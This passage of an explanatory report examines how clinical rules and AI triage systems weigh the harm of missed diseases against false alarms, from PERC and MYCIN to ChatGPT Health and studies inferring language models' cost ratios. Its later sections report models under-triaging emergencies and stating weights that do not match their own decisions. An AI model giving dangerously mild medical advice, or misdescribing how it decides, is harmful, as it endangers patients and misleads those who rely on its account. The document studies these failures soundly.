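Acting once a probability reaches 2% implies a harm ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. For PERC, this means that failing to test someone with a clot counts as 49 times as bad as needlessly testing someone without one. The rule's developers set this ratio when they chose the limit, so its users never have to state one.

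A rule can also suit people whose ratios differ. In the 2008 study, doctors put the chance of embolism below 15% for 5,425 patients, of whom 3.0%, or about 163, had clots. The rule cleared 1,666 of the 5,425 patients, and 15 of those it cleared had clots. About 148 of the other 3,759, or 3.9%, therefore had clots. Leaving the cleared group untested is right for anyone whose ratio is below about 110, and testing the others is right for anyone whose ratio is above about 24. As a policy for these two groups, the rule suits anyone whose ratio is between about 24 and 110.

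This range depends on how common embolism is where doctors use the rule. According to BestBETs, a site that reviews evidence for emergency doctors, PERC keeps the risk below a similar limit, 1.8%, only where 7% of patients or fewer have an embolism. The review of 12 studies found that passing all eight criteria multiplies the odds of embolism by 0.17. If 20% of a clinic's patients had an embolism, about 4% of the patients the rule cleared would still have one. Leaving them untested would then be right only at ratios below about 24.

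The doctor's initial judgment is meant to prevent this, but MDCalc, a medical reference site, notes that such judgments are subjective. In the 2008 study, doctors ranked patients' risk in the right order but often overestimated it. Among patients they had given a 15% to 40% chance of having a clot, only 10.4% had one.

### One trade-off for every patient

The main objection to a fixed rule is that it doesn't account for a treatment being unusually dangerous for one patient. Suppose a hospital gives the mild drug from the two-drug example to anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.05%. For a typical patient with a probability of 0.1%, the drug reduces expected harm by a net 45 micromorts. But for a patient with a 2% chance of an allergic reaction as bad as 50,000 micromorts, the drug's expected harm is 1,005 micromorts instead of 5. If that patient also has a 0.1% probability of disease,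 following the rule causes a net expected harm of 955 micromorts.

An exception for patients with this allergy would also be too rigid. If such a patient had a 10% probability of disease, the drug would remove 5,000 micromorts of expected harm and add 1,005, so the patient should take it.

MYCIN first recommended normal adult doses for everyone, but its builders soon had to allow for age and kidney function, according to Bennett and Scott in *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection*. The builders also wrote a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, because the drug can damage developing bones and teeth. The rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, which made it a strong objection but not an absolute ban. MYCIN could still recommend a drug despite a mild objection if the other grounds for using it were strong.

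*Prescribing of tetracycline to children less than 8 years old* (Ray, Federspiel and Schaffner, 1977) reports on nearly 59,000 children in Tennessee's Medicaid programme. Paediatric experts saw virtually no reason to give the drug at that age, but over two years 7% of the children received it, and 27% of the participating physicians prescribed it. A simple computer warning might have prevented many of those prescriptions.

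The same warning could be dangerous for a child who might have Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection that can kill within days. The standard treatment is doxycycline, a tetracycline. Suppose the untreated infection is as bad as 200,000 micromorts, stained teeth are as bad as 100, and the drug always cures the infection but always stains the teeth. Treatment is then worthwhile at any probability of infection above 0.05%. If a child has a 1% chance of the infection, a ban on all tetracyclines leaves that child worse off by an expected 1,900 micromorts.

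Even that calculation overstates the harm of doxycycline. Dental Products Report describes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which dentists could find no difference between the teeth of children who had taken doxycycline before the age of 8 and those who had not. If a rule names only the drug and the age, a reader cannot tell from it that the reason for the rule has disappeared. A decision-theoretic system can also go out of date, but a builder who learns of the study can find the number for tooth damage and change it.

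### When a crude rule is good enough

Defenders of rules can reply that a complex model is better only if its numbers are accurate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in the 1970s that adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights often predicts about as well as a model that estimates the weights from data, and can do better when data are scarce. Each estimated weight contains some error, and with few cases those errors can exceed the benefit of unequal weights.

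The embolism study shows how easily a model can have too little data. The study's form had 72 fields, and a hospital could finish enrolling after 500 patients. At the study's average rate, about 35 of them would have a clot. A model with a separate weight for each field would have about twice as many weights as clots to learn from. PERC has eight questions, and a yes to any of them has the same effect.

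A crude rule still has to be shown to work in patients, and the success of PERC is not evidence for an untested warning. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, argues that the benefits of such rules are generally unproven. Morgenstern, an emergency doctor, used a score for HIV risk after needle injuries with many patients, then could not find any account of how its author had created it.

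The research on simple rules also addresses only part of the objection, because it measures how well a rule predicts disease. A patient who is allergic to a drug may have the same probability of disease as one who isn't, but the drug is more likely to harm the allergic patient.

Builders can use decision theory once, when writing a rule, instead of running the calculation for each patient. *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1986) used it to evaluate a rule from MYCIN, and the 2% limit for PERC came from a similar calculation. A hospital could publish the range of harm ratios for which each rule is right, such as 24 to 110 for PERC. Doctors could then follow the rule quickly for most patients and reconsider it for someone whose treatment risks or preferences put the ratio outside that range.

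## Do systems with no stated weights miss dangerous diseases?

A program can fail a student with meningitis by leaving the disease off its list, ranking it too low to be noticed, or naming it but advising the student to wait until tomorrow to see a doctor. Researchers have found signs of all three failures in systems that state no weights for the harm of a missed disease. The evidence is clearest for advice that is not urgent enough. There is much less evidence on whether the diseases left off the lists are the dangerous ones, because few studies have counted dangerous diseases separately.

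### Missing from the list, or too far down it

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, four commercial programs that returned ranked lists of diseases. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases. The programs gave the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, they suggested fewer than half of the diseases that the experts thought reasonable, but each program also suggested about two diseases per case that the experts had not considered and found relevant. Kassirer (1994), one of the two physicians who had worked out the treatment threshold, gave the programs a C in the accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

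A program can miss a disease because its builders never included it or because the program scored it too low. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, recorded these causes separately for the same 105 cases. The difference matters because utilities can raise the ranking of a disease with a low score but can't add one that the program doesn't contain.

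Later tests show how often the right disease is on the list but not at the top. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, entered 45 written cases into 23 online symptom checkers, programs that tell the public what might be wrong and how soon to seek care. The checkers put the correct disease first in 34% of 770 trials and in the top 20 in 58%. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, repeated the audit with apps available in 2020. The median app put the correct disease first in 45.5% of cases, and the median for the top ten was 71.1%. In both audits, the correct disease was on the list but below first place about a quarter of the time. However, a user could easily notice a disease listed second, and neither team reported how many of these diseases were dangerous.

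Like the Leeds trial, most tests of diagnostic programs count all errors equally, so they cannot show whether the missed diseases were the dangerous ones. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) observe in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* that almost all evaluations using the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences have assessed only the final diagnosis. A program can do well on that measure and still list the possible diseases poorly. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, describes a study in which language models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the facts, but did poorly at earlier steps such as making that list. A doctor needs to see meningitis on the list before the spinal fluid results come back.

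*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2026) did measure how many dangerous diseases a model listed. The researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on teaching cases for which physicians had already agreed on the "cannot-miss" diagnoses. In 18 cases with at least one such diagnosis, the researchers gave the model only what a doctor would know when the patient arrived. Its lists of possible diagnoses contained a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, but 62% or less in about a quarter of the cases.

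That result was not significantly better than those of GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees, even though o1-preview earned a perfect score for its written reasoning on the same teaching cases in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for the senior doctors. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a modest advantage in covering the dangerous possibilities. The measure also ignores how high the model ranked each disease and what it advised doing, but it is more relevant to whether systems miss dangerous diseases than a count of correct answers.

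### Symptom checkers: better diagnoses, more missed emergencies

Dangerous errors are easier to find in triage advice, because researchers can sort the cases by how urgently each patient needs care. Semigran and colleagues tested symptom checkers on 15 emergencies, 15 non-urgent cases that needed a doctor, and 15 cases that people could treat at home. The checkers gave the right advice in 80% of trials with emergencies but only 33% of trials with home-treatment cases, so they mostly erred towards caution.

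By 2020 this had changed. The figures below come from Schmieding and colleagues and cover only apps that could recommend all three levels of care.

| | 2015 (11 apps) | 2020 (17 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that received less urgent advice | 27 of 130 (21%) | 86 of 202 (43%) |
| Home-treatment cases advised to seek some care | 69 of 127 (54%) | 105 of 193 (54%) |
| Home-treatment cases sent to emergency care | 23 of 127 (18%) | 6 of 193 (3%) |
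| Over-triage errors for each under-triage error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The apps had become better at naming diseases and sent far fewer people to hospital with trivial complaints, but they missed twice the proportion of emergencies as before. The median app recognised 52% of the emergencies in 2020, while the median member of the public, judging the same cases without an app, recognised 73%.

Part of the rise in missed emergencies may come from how the researchers scored the apps. Three apps in the 2020 audit gave separate advice for each disease on the list. Schmieding and colleagues counted the advice for the top-ranked disease, while Semigran and colleagues had counted the most urgent advice. Users might do either, but those who follow only the advice for the most likely disease make the mistake that utilities are supposed to prevent. The rise may also partly reflect differences in the apps tested,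 since the two audits had only eight triage apps in common.

The apps often gave the wrong advice even when their diagnosis was correct. In 2020 they ranked the right disease first in 234 trials that also produced triage advice, but the advice was wrong in 88 of these trials and too mild in 42 of those 88. Better probabilities could not have helped much in these trials, since the right disease was already ranked first. Schmieding and colleagues suggest that developers may have assigned the wrong level of urgency to the disease, although differences between countries' health systems could explain some of the disagreement.

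Neither team examined how the apps calculated their advice, so some apps may have weighed harms without publishing the weights. The apps also varied widely. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested one app on cases based on real patients whom health services had triaged wrongly. The app's advice was accurate in 91% of these cases and safe in 94%.

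### Babylon, a system that did state its weights

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) describes a symptom checker that Babylon Health, a London company, built around an explicit utility model. A Bayesian network calculated the probability of each disease from the patient's symptoms and risk factors. For each of six possible recommendations, from self-care to calling an ambulance, the program calculated the expected harm across all the diseases, then added a penalty that was higher for more urgent care. It recommended the option with the lowest total.

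The developers fitted the costs to simulated and real clinical cases rather than asking patients. They also added red-flag rules that overrode the utility model's advice for certain combinations of symptoms. The list of diseases the patient saw depended on severity as well as probability.

Babylon tested the system in June 2018 against seven doctors, using 100 written cases. General practitioners played the patients and answered questions from both the doctors and the program. An independent judge then set the range of acceptable advice for each case. Advice below this range counted as unsafe, and advice above it as too cautious. Three general practitioners employed by Babylon repeated the judging.

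| Judge | Safe advice: Babylon | Safe advice: doctors | Too cautious: Babylon | Too cautious: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 97.0% | 93.1% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Babylon GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Babylon GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Babylon GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 9.0% | 3.5% |

All four judges rated the program slightly safer than the average doctor, but it was also more often too cautious. Its lists included the patient's disease a little less often, in 80.0% of cases against 83.9% for the doctors. A system that adds up harm over every possible disease can give safe advice even when it doesn't list the patient's disease.

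This study is the closest to a test of stated weights, but it has serious weaknesses. Baker and colleagues did not run the program without its utilities or without its red-flag rules, so nobody can tell which of them made the advice safe. The margin was about four cases in a hundred, Babylon employed most of the researchers, and every case involved a disease already in the program. Management in Practice, a publication for managers of doctors' surgeries, reported on a letter from the academics Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong, who found no convincing evidence in the study that the system could perform better than doctors.

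When Babylon tested its program on cases from the 2015 audit, it left out tetanus, which the developers had not yet added because it is rare in the United Kingdom. Tetanus can kill, but a vaccine and prompt treatment are available. Although the program weighed harms, this could not help a patient with tetanus, because the developers had first chosen which diseases to include by how common they were.

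### The ChatGPT Health test

Language models usually give medical advice without stated weights. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 prompts. Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three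 physicians had independently set the correct level, using clinical guidelines. Half of the cases were clear, with one correct level, and the other half were "edge cases", for which two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

| Correct advice in clear cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
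| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 65% of responses, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, but sent none of these patients to hospital.

But the headline figure depends on only two emergencies. One patient had an asthma attack and had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery.

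| Emergency | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 128 |

The single asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. If the textbook emergencies are included, the under-triage rate falls from 52% to 17%. So the test shows that ChatGPT Health could fail nearly every time on one dangerous case while getting others right every time, not that it would miss half of all emergencies. Meningitis, the standard example of a disease that a ranked list might place too low, was among the cases it got right, at least in its textbook form.

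The system missed these emergencies even though it noticed the disease. With ketoacidosis, it identified the condition but called it "early" or "mild" and recommended care outside hospital. With the asthma attack, it noted that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing breathing, then reasoned that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Proof is far too high a standard if a missed emergency is much worse than a needless trip to hospital. If it is 10 times worse, a chance of about 9% is enough to justify the trip. A model's explanation may not reveal how it reached its answer, however, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) has since reanalysed the cases to test whether wrong probabilities or wrong weights caused the misses.

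Comments from friends and family affected only the edge cases. Some were falsely reassuring, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, and others were falsely alarming. The system's advice shifted in 3.3% of responses without a remark and 13.3% with one. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. This is a weakness, since a friend's opinion is poor evidence about a disease and has no bearing on how much harm the disease would do. But 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range that physicians had accepted. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out an important one.

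The test also showed that a fixed warning, which bypasses the main calculation, still needs a trigger that identifies the right patients. ChatGPT Health could display a crisis helpline banner to people who mentioned suicidal thoughts. The researchers tested seven such scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

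### How much the answer format matters

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test itself caused many of the misses. The prompts required the system to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers gave an asthma case of their own to five general models, 25 times with forced letters and 25 times with free text. With letters, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. With free text, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

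On the original prompts, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 16 variants of both the asthma and the ketoacidosis case, even when it had to answer with a letter, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Removing the exam-style instructions helped some models and hurt others. Across 17 scenarios, more natural messages raised the share of correct advice only from 63.6% to 70.1%.

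The critique is persuasive about the 52% figure, which could have been very different with another prompt, but it is a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the service because it was unavailable in their region, and its written explanations, not just its letters, described the asthma attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now". The service also ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

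Newer models still under-triage some patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. All three received the same cases, so the risk of dangerously mild advice depended on which chatbot a patient used.

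### Harm from what the advice leaves out

A system can also name the right disease and the right urgency but omit a test or treatment that the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten altered versions of each. Three physicians rated every plausible action in each case, 4,249 actions in total. They judged whether an action's benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly a patient might suffer if the doctor took a harmful action or failed to take a beneficial one. These ratings give the benchmark explicit weights, which the systems it tests lack.

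Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. If a doctor had followed a system's advice exactly, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases would have carried a potential for severe harm, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

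This is good evidence that omission is the main danger, but most of the omissions may not have been missed diseases. Many involved counselling or follow-up, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the system had implied it without stating it. The cases also came from outpatient consultations, so few would have been emergencies like the asthma attack.

The same researchers ran a trial in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without help from AI. Plans written with AI were better on average, but physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own plans.

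What a model leaves out can also depend on the subject of the question. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores harm from omission on a scale from 0 to 4, includes emergencies and questions about harm reduction, which means making a risky situation safer. GPT-5.2 scored a perfect 0 on several of the emergencies but averaged 3.2 over five answers to one harm-reduction question. Anthropic's Opus averaged 0 on that same question.

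### What written cases cannot show

Whoever writes up a case for a test has already done part of the doctor's work by deciding which facts matter. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or stress the wrong ones. UCSF CODEX, a research centre on diagnosis, describes a study in which a language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but became much less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some users left out important details or misunderstood the model's first answer. The model sometimes focused too much on a single term, or gave different answers to people with similar symptoms.

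Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that their test was, if anything, too easy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think it could have been too easy or too hard, since a chatbot in a real conversation can ask about whatever the patient left out. Who is right probably depends on how often the chatbot asks, and neither study let it ask questions.

Some studies have used real patients or their records. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* found that in an emergency department, the app Ada had the right diagnosis among its top three for 63.3% of patients, compared with 70% for physicians. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 79 emergency patients in Boston. At the first assessment, it named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, while two senior doctors did so in 54.4% and 48.1%. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers,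 told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But clinicians had written those records, and the score, like Ada's, counted correct diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors are mostly deciding how urgent a case is and what to do next.

The proportion of emergencies in a test is also artificial. A third of the symptom-checker cases were emergencies, surely a far higher share than among the people who use such apps. If 1 in 100 users had an emergency, a miss rate of 17% would mean about two missed emergencies per 1,000 users, and a rate of 52% about five. Converting the published percentages into numbers of patients requires knowing who uses these systems and why.

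Patients in written test cases also don't get better or worse, so physicians have to judge whether the advice was correct, and they disagree. Babylon's judges rated the same 100 pieces of advice, and the share they considered safe ranged from 81% to 97%. A real patient with asthma who is told to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" might feel worse that evening and go to hospital anyway, or might take the advice to mean that it is safe to go to bed.

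## Are the misses errors of probability or of weighting?

ChatGPT Health may have told the asthma patient to wait because it estimated that an emergency was very unlikely, or because it estimated that one was fairly likely but gave too little weight to the harm of missing it. Better medical knowledge or reasoning would correct an error of probability but do little for an error of weighting, which calls for a lower threshold for sending people to hospital.

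Scoring programs on whether their advice is correct doesn't show which of these errors they made. Suppose the clinic thinks a missed meningitis is 100 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, so the student with a stiff neck should go if the probability of meningitis is above about 1%. Two programs both tell the student to wait until tomorrow. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.1%, so it has applied the clinic's weights correctly to a bad estimate. The other correctly estimates 3.4%, but its advice treats a missed case as less than 29 times as bad as a needless trip.

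### Inferring the weights from the advice

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin and colleagues tried to separate these errors using the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They described a patient and asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning consequences. In a separate query, they described the same patient and asked whether to go to the emergency room now, yes or no. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of written reasoning before the answer.

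By the treatment threshold formula, a model that says yes whenever its own probability is at least 20% is acting on a cost ratio of 4. Real answers don't switch so cleanly from no to yes, so the researchers fitted a curve to them. The method comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* With only two possible answers, it amounts to

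P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(pM − (1 − p)N))

Here p is the model's stated probability, M is the harm of a missed emergency and N is the harm of an unnecessary referral. The computer finds the values of M and N that make the model's answers most likely. Yes and no are equally likely when pM = (1 − p)N, so the ratio of M to N determines the threshold. Their absolute sizes affect only how sharply the answers switch between yes and no around that threshold.

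The method assumes that a model's stated probability is close to the one behind its advice. To check how much this matters, Yamin, Tang and colleagues added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average. The typical inferred ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. For most models in the triage study, a single ratio combined with the model's own probabilities reproduced 80% to 100% of its decisions.

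Asking a model what weights it uses is easier than inferring them from its decisions, but the answers are unreliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this on four diagnostic problems, including heart disease and fever in children, where a model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. With minimal reasoning, the weights GPT-5 reported matched only 24% of its decisions, while the inferred weights matched 82%. With high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%. The inferred weights had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions, but stated weights that match only a quarter of a model's decisions do not describe how it decides.

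### Good rankings, different thresholds

The main triage comparison used 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. Yamin and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each model ranked the cases. This area is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With reasoning set to high, the models scored 0.95 to 0.99.

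| | Emergencies sent to hospital | Other patients sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| Other models, with no costs stated | 94% to 100% | 12% to 28% |

GPT-5 mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, also ranked the cases well. When the researchers told it that missing an emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. When they repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, counting borderline patients as emergencies, the models ranked the cases less well, at 0.88 to 0.94. Giving GPT-5 mini the same instruction raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 30%. The researchers conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital, not from failing to recognise emergencies.

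Whether the other models' advice was better depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip, and on how common emergencies are among users. ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms. A model at the worse end of both ranges in the table would have missed about 4 and raised about 143. Its advice does less harm overall if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless trip. That threshold applies when one case in nine is an emergency, as in this set of cases. If the true figure among users were 1 in 100, the same error rates would put the threshold at about 39 times as bad.

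The study is good evidence that weighting matters, but it doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's misses. The researchers could not rerun the product, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions. They could only show that the product's published decisions resembled GPT-5 mini's more than any other model's.

ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5 mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Changing the weights moves a system along its curve, usually catching more emergencies but also raising more false alarms, and can't lift a system that lies below the curve. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have followed any single set of weights. Stating the harms of each kind of error helped GPT-5 mini without adding false alarms, which supports this explanation because it suggests that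 the instruction made the advice more consistent as well as more cautious.

The inferred default ratios are another reason for doubt. They varied widely with the model and the level of reasoning, but all favoured safety moderately to strongly. The product leaned against sending people to hospital, which probably wasn't due to its model's default alone. OpenAI's instructions may have contributed, or the original test's four levels of urgency may have led to less urgent advice than a yes-or-no question does.

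Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which makes the two kinds of error harder to tell apart. Suppose a model refers every patient to whom it gives at least a 20% probability of an emergency, so that its inferred ratio is 4. If only 5% of the patients it rates at 20% have an emergency, the effective ratio is 19. The inferred ratio describes how a model acts on its own probabilities, which may differ from the actual trade-off for its patients.

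### Misses that come from the scoring

Some of the misses may be errors of neither probability nor weighting. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, extended their earlier critique by giving six models the original test's 60 basic cases, with the same facts presented in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses to the original exam-style prompt. The rate was 50% when the facts came in a patient's own words and the models answered freely, and 21% when they had to answer that same message with a letter.

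This complicates the group's earlier finding that answering in free text helped models avoid bad answers. Every free-text "miss" was advice to see someone the same day, which the scorers had to class as "within 24 to 48 hours". Most of these answers also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department at once if a blood sugar reading was high. A patient who followed such advice could well have reached hospital in time.

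A physician who reviewed the answers also disagreed with the original test's label for the asthma case, which accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's misses. Two doctors can agree on the chance that such a patient will get worse and still disagree about whether that chance justifies a trip to hospital. The "correct" answer in a triage test therefore depends partly on how the harms of going to hospital are weighed against the harms of staying home, and a model can fail the test by weighing them differently.

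### Stating the costs in a prompt

If a model's default weights are wrong, the simplest remedy is to tell it which weights to use. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, ranging from a missed emergency being one hundredth as bad as an unnecessary referral to it being 100 times as bad. The prompt listed the loss from each mistake and told the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

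GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek models did so only when they could reason in writing. Without it, their inferred ratios stayed high and barely changed, even when the prompt made unnecessary referrals the worse mistake. The inferred ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme. Results were similar when the prompt gave a probability threshold instead of a weight for each mistake.

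The earlier study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues was less encouraging. After the researchers stated a set of costs, GPT-5's inferred ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. They also found that correcting the probability can disturb the weighting. When they put the true probability of disease in the prompt, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. This made it hard to predict the benefit of better probabilities from the models' earlier weights.

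### Setting the threshold from local cases

A hospital could avoid relying on a model to follow instructions by asking it only for a probability and letting ordinary software apply the threshold. Yamin and colleagues suggest finding that threshold from cases that local clinicians have reviewed:

1. The clinicians decide which patients needed emergency care and how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.
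2. The model gives a probability for each case.
3. The software tries different thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a hospital reviews 200 cases, including 20 emergencies, and gets these invented results.

| Refer at or above | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost if a miss counts as 10 | Total cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
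| 30% | 1 | 25 | 35 | 75 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 58 | 258 |

At a ratio of 10, the formula puts the threshold at 9%, but 30% works better on the reviewed cases. This model overstates the risk, so a reported 30% corresponds to a lower actual risk. The method requires only that the model rank patients in roughly the right order. If the hospital preferred to state the harms in the prompt, it would have to specify a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, to get the effect of 10.

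The main weakness is the small number of emergencies. If they made up 1% of cases, a sample of 200 would contain about two, and one more miss at the 30% threshold would raise the total from 35 to 45. The researchers also chose their best thresholds on the same cases they used to score them, so the results look better than they would on new patients. A hospital would have to repeat the exercise whenever its model or its mix of patients changed.

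Different clinics would also need different targets. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage advice for Nigerian primary care, scores models under three sets of penalties. One set, for places with plenty of hospital room, has a penalty of 50 for a missed emergency. Another, for places with nearly full hospitals, has a penalty of 8 for a needless urgent referral and a lower penalty for a missed emergency.

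### Models that hold the information but don't use it

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found much weaker responses to stated costs. They tested four models from 2024 whose internal calculations anyone can inspect: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each model read the records of 768 women and classified each woman's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, in one of three wordings.

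The researchers first checked whether the models contained the necessary information. They recorded a model's internal activity at each stage of its calculation, averaged it separately for two groups of prompts, and tested which average a new case was closer to. This simple method recovered a patient's actual risk about as well as standard statistical programs predicted it, with an area under the curve of 0.81 to 0.83. It could also identify whether the prompt had made missed cases or false alarms more harmful. Differences in the prompts' text explain part of this second result, but the information was still present at the stages where the answer began to form.

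They then tested whether the models used the information. Making a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of twice as bad, should push the answer towards HIGH. Making a false alarm worse by the same amount should push it towards LOW. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed for most patients, and these were the two larger models with the original wording. In most of the others, a larger number pushed the answer the same way whichever mistake it described, so the models seemed to react to the size of the number without connecting it to the right error.

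Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect. The original prompt said that the cost of a false negative was a given number of times the cost of a false positive, and explained both terms. Raising that number moved the larger Qwen model in the right direction for 94% of patients. When the prompt instead called a missed diagnosis that many times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", raising the number moved the model in the right direction for 2 patients out of 768.

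The count of 2 in 12 is somewhat harsh. When Liu and colleagues compared ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, the larger Llama model's average response also changed in the right direction with both rewordings. The question may have been confusing too. A patient's risk of diabetes doesn't depend on the cost of a mistake, so a model that took the request to classify that risk literally could ignore the costs and keep its answer the same. It would still have no reason to change its answer in the wrong direction.

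With no weights stated for misses and false alarms, all four models rated most women HIGH. They flagged 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes, but also 51% to 72% of those who did not. Unlike ChatGPT Health, they erred on the side of false alarms, so an unstated weighting can be wrong in either direction.

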